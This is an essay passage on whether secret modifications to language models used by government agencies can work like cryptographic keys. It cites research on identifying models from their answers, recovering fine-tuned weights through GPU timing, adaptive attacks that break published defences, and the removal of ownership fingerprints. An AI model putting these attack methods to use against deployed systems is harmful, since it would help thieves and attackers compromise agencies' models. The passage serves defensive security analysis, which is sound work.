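Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys at will essential, but also an "avantage trompeur" (deceptive advantage), because an army could not count on doing so in the confusion of a long campaign. For the same reason, an agency that plans to switch models after a theft should practise the switch beforehand.

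Approving several versions in advance would make the change much faster but would limit the size of the key. An agency with four approved versions has a key of at most two bits and three more models to keep safe.

### What a model's answers reveal

Using a secret modification shouldn't reveal it, just as using a good cipher doesn't reveal its key. Carlini and colleagues describe a defense that fails this test, in which a defender adds the same random numbers to every output of a classifier. An attacker can estimate the original output and subtract it from the one they see to recover the numbers. Someone with a stolen checkpoint is well placed to try something similar, because the old copy shows roughly how the unmodified model would have answered.

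The thief doesn't need to reconstruct the modification exactly. Training the stolen copy to imitate the deployed system's answers, as Angell and colleagues did with other models, could make attacks transfer better.

A thief may first want to know which model an application runs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built a tool that identifies the model from its answers to a few chosen queries. They trained it on 42 models under many system prompts and randomness settings, and some of the simulated applications also added retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In tests with settings not used in training, the tool identified the right model 90% of the time after three queries and 95.3% after eight. In the terms used above, the choice among 42 models is a secret of about 5.4 bits, and eight answers usually reveal it.

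The tool had the most trouble telling closely related models apart. Its lowest score was for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it recognized about 85% of the time and often confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model. Still, it recognized one of those versions, Smaug-Llama-3-70B, 92% of the time, so even a model and its fine-tuned version usually answer differently enough to tell apart.

A secret variant would be harder to identify, because the tool needs examples of a model's answers to compare with new ones. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and added only a record of its answers afterwards, accuracy fell to 81%. For a variant with no record at all, the closest match might well be its parent. Knowing the parent would help a thief who has stolen several checkpoints choose which one to use. Matching models by their jailbreak failures, as Chang and colleagues did,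 could also help with that choice.

Hiding the model's identity is difficult. Refusing or replacing answers to the two most revealing kinds of query cut the tool's accuracy in identifying the model by more than half, but switching to other kinds of query restored most of it. An attacker could even identify the model from ordinary requests that an office assistant can't refuse, such as rewriting a sentence or summarizing a paragraph, by sending enough of them.

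On a closed network, the thief can't see the modified model's answers, so the modification is more likely to stay secret, unless the developer also offers that model or a very similar one to the public.

### What the same break-in would take

A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, and an organization can keep it in a special chip that uses the key without releasing it. A modified model is much harder to keep secret. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, and every group of servers that runs it needs a copy. If the developer keeps the original and the modified model in the same place, a thief who can copy one can probably copy the other. A thief who has both doesn't need to guess the modification, so the effective key is zero bits, however the developer chose the modification.

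Separate storage avoids this. For example, an agency could do the secret part of the training inside its own closed network and never send the result back to the developer. It would also have to protect the training examples and the random seed, just as Neo's developer must protect the hidden data. Developers disclose so little about their government variants that outsiders can't tell whether any are trained and stored this way.

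An attacker who has the original weights may also find the secret ones easier to steal. *Decepticon* (Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examined 70 pretrained models and 170 fine-tuned ones, mostly of types much smaller than today's chatbots. In the pairs compared, nearly half of the weights differed by less than 0.002 between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Two models with different bases were at least 20 times further apart.

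They used this similarity in an attack on a model they couldn't inspect. They identified its base model by timing the small programs that a graphics processor runs, since fine-tuned models had nearly the same timing pattern as their base. They then used the base's weights as a starting point for recovering the victim model's weights. The resulting copy matched the victim model's predictions over 94% of the time.

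The attacker has to monitor the victim's hardware, so insiders and other users of a shared server are more of a danger than someone who can only send a document. The timing pattern also depends heavily on the software that runs the model, so an agency with its own software might be harder to identify. But a short fine-tune leaves an attacker so little to recover that a developer shouldn't treat the changed weights like a long random key.

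### Defences built around an explicit key

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) tried to give image classifiers something closer to a real key. They shuffled the pixels of every picture into a fixed secret order before the classifier received it, and trained the classifier on pictures shuffled the same way. The attacker may know the design, the training data and the final answers, but not the order.

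Their pictures have 784 pixels, which can be ordered in $784!$ ways, so a key is about 6,400 bits. They report that the method worked well against two standard attacks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. As with Neo, though, the number of possible keys doesn't measure how often an attack built under one key works under another.

Taran and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who sees the shuffled pictures inside the system could easily work out the key, so they assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or chip. That assumption holds if the thief has only an older, unshuffled model, but not if the thief can watch the current server.

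AprilPyone and Kiya developed a related defence in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), which uses a key to transform each picture in blocks. They say that attackers can't extract the key from the model or its training data, and that the developer can replace it by retraining. Changing the key therefore takes about as much computing as training a new model. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledged that the previous key-based defence can be bypassed by carefully designed adaptive attacks and is hard to train on large collections such as ImageNet. It proposed a successor, but also cited a study showing that cryptographic principles alone don't stop efficient attacks.

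*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) builds the key into the network itself. Its motivating example is a company that sells the same image classifier in home security cameras and in bank vaults. An attacker can't experiment on the bank's camera but can buy the cheap home camera. An agency that uses a lightly modified version of a public model is in much the same position as the bank.

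In Sitatapatra, the key is a formula with a limit. For example, one key requires $2x^2+3x+5$ to stay below 6, where $x$ is an activation. During training, the developer penalizes activations that break the limit, so ordinary pictures rarely break it afterwards. If a picture breaks it, the system raises an alarm. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, recommends changing the key when attackers learn how to avoid the alarm.

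The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test on CIFAR10, the researchers built attacks on a network with one key and used them on a network with a different key. The second network classified only 21% of the pictures from a CW attack correctly, but its alarm caught 95.5% of them. With PGD, it classified 61% correctly, compared with 94% of normal pictures, and the alarm caught only 0.3%. The network therefore misclassified more than a third of the PGD pictures without raising an alarm.

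Shumailov and colleagues also found that a key can offer little protection against attacks built under a similar one. When they changed $3x$ to $4x$ in the formula above, attacks built under the new key worked almost equally well under the old one, although the reverse was not true. They suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen keys, or five to six bits, for mass-market cameras.

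It isn't obvious how to do any of this for language models. A developer could secretly renumber a model's tokens and reorder its internal table to match, but the model would give the same answers as before, so attacks written in ordinary text would still work. A change that scrambled the text itself would probably require a lot of retraining.

### Why the testers must know the defence

Many published defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. A normal test measures how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an attacker needs to find only one failure. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion. Testing with well-known attacks isn't enough either, because their designers tuned them for older defences.

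Gradient masking is the classic example. Some defences make the gradient useless, so attacks that follow it fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues overcame such defences by changing the loss used in the search and by replacing parts of the system that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not very well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

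More recently, Nasery and colleagues tested ten ownership fingerprints for language models. The roles of attacker and defender are reversed here, so the attacker runs a copied model and wants to hide where it came from. The attacker knows how the fingerprinting method works but not which secret queries the owner will use, much as Kerckhoffs's principle prescribes.

The attacks defeated eight of the ten methods completely, another in 94% of cases and the last in 65%, while keeping the models useful. In several methods, the owner had trained the model to give a particular answer to a secret query, which made the model assign that answer an unusually high probability. An attacker who didn't know the query could still suppress the most likely opening words whenever their probability was too high. A secret modification to an agency's model could fail in a similar way if its effects are easy to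 recognize or work around.

A fair test of a secret modification would give the testers everything a well-informed thief might have. That includes every leaked version of the model, a full description of the modification method and enough computing power to make many variants. The testers would not have the current weights, but they should be able to query the deployed system if it is open to the public. A second test should include the current weights, so that the agency knows how bad things would be if they leaked.

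Carlini and colleagues add that a defence shouldn't be called broken because it fails under conditions that its designers excluded. For example, if a key-based defence assumes that the server is protected, defeating it by reading the server's memory doesn't count as breaking it. But the agency has to decide whether its own servers are protected.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should not depend on keeping anything but the key secret. Keeping the weights secret as well can still slow an attacker down, so the principle is not a reason for an agency to publish them. An effective key of two bits would be far too weak for encryption, but it would cut the chance that a single hostile document succeeds to one in four. Like switching between models at random, this helps much less against a thief who can keep trying.

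Giving each customer a different version could also help trace a theft. Shumailov and colleagues trained a program to identify which of four keys an attack was built under. It was right 72% of the time for one simple type of attack and 40% for a mixture of three types, compared with 25% for guessing. If the program were more accurate, a developer that intercepted a hostile picture might learn whose copy had leaked.

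Secrecy makes outside testing harder, however. Fewer people can look for a variant's weaknesses, and some of those who find them will be enemies. An auditor who tests the commercial model can't be sure that the results apply to a government variant with undisclosed training. The agency could let auditors test the variant in private, but each extra person who knows the secret could leak it.

Secrecy can also create false confidence. Kerckhoffs describes how a coded telegram from a military attaché reached the French war ministry while the official with the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. Until then, the ministry had trusted the cipher. Kerckhoffs blamed such misplaced trust partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking, and he wanted military schools to teach the subject openly.

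A developer could follow his advice without giving away the model in use. It could publish its method of modification and let outside researchers attack retired versions that were made the same way and that no agency still runs. Each released version would help a thief learn how the developer's models tend to vary, so the developer should release only a few, and only if it expects the method to withstand what a thief could learn from them.
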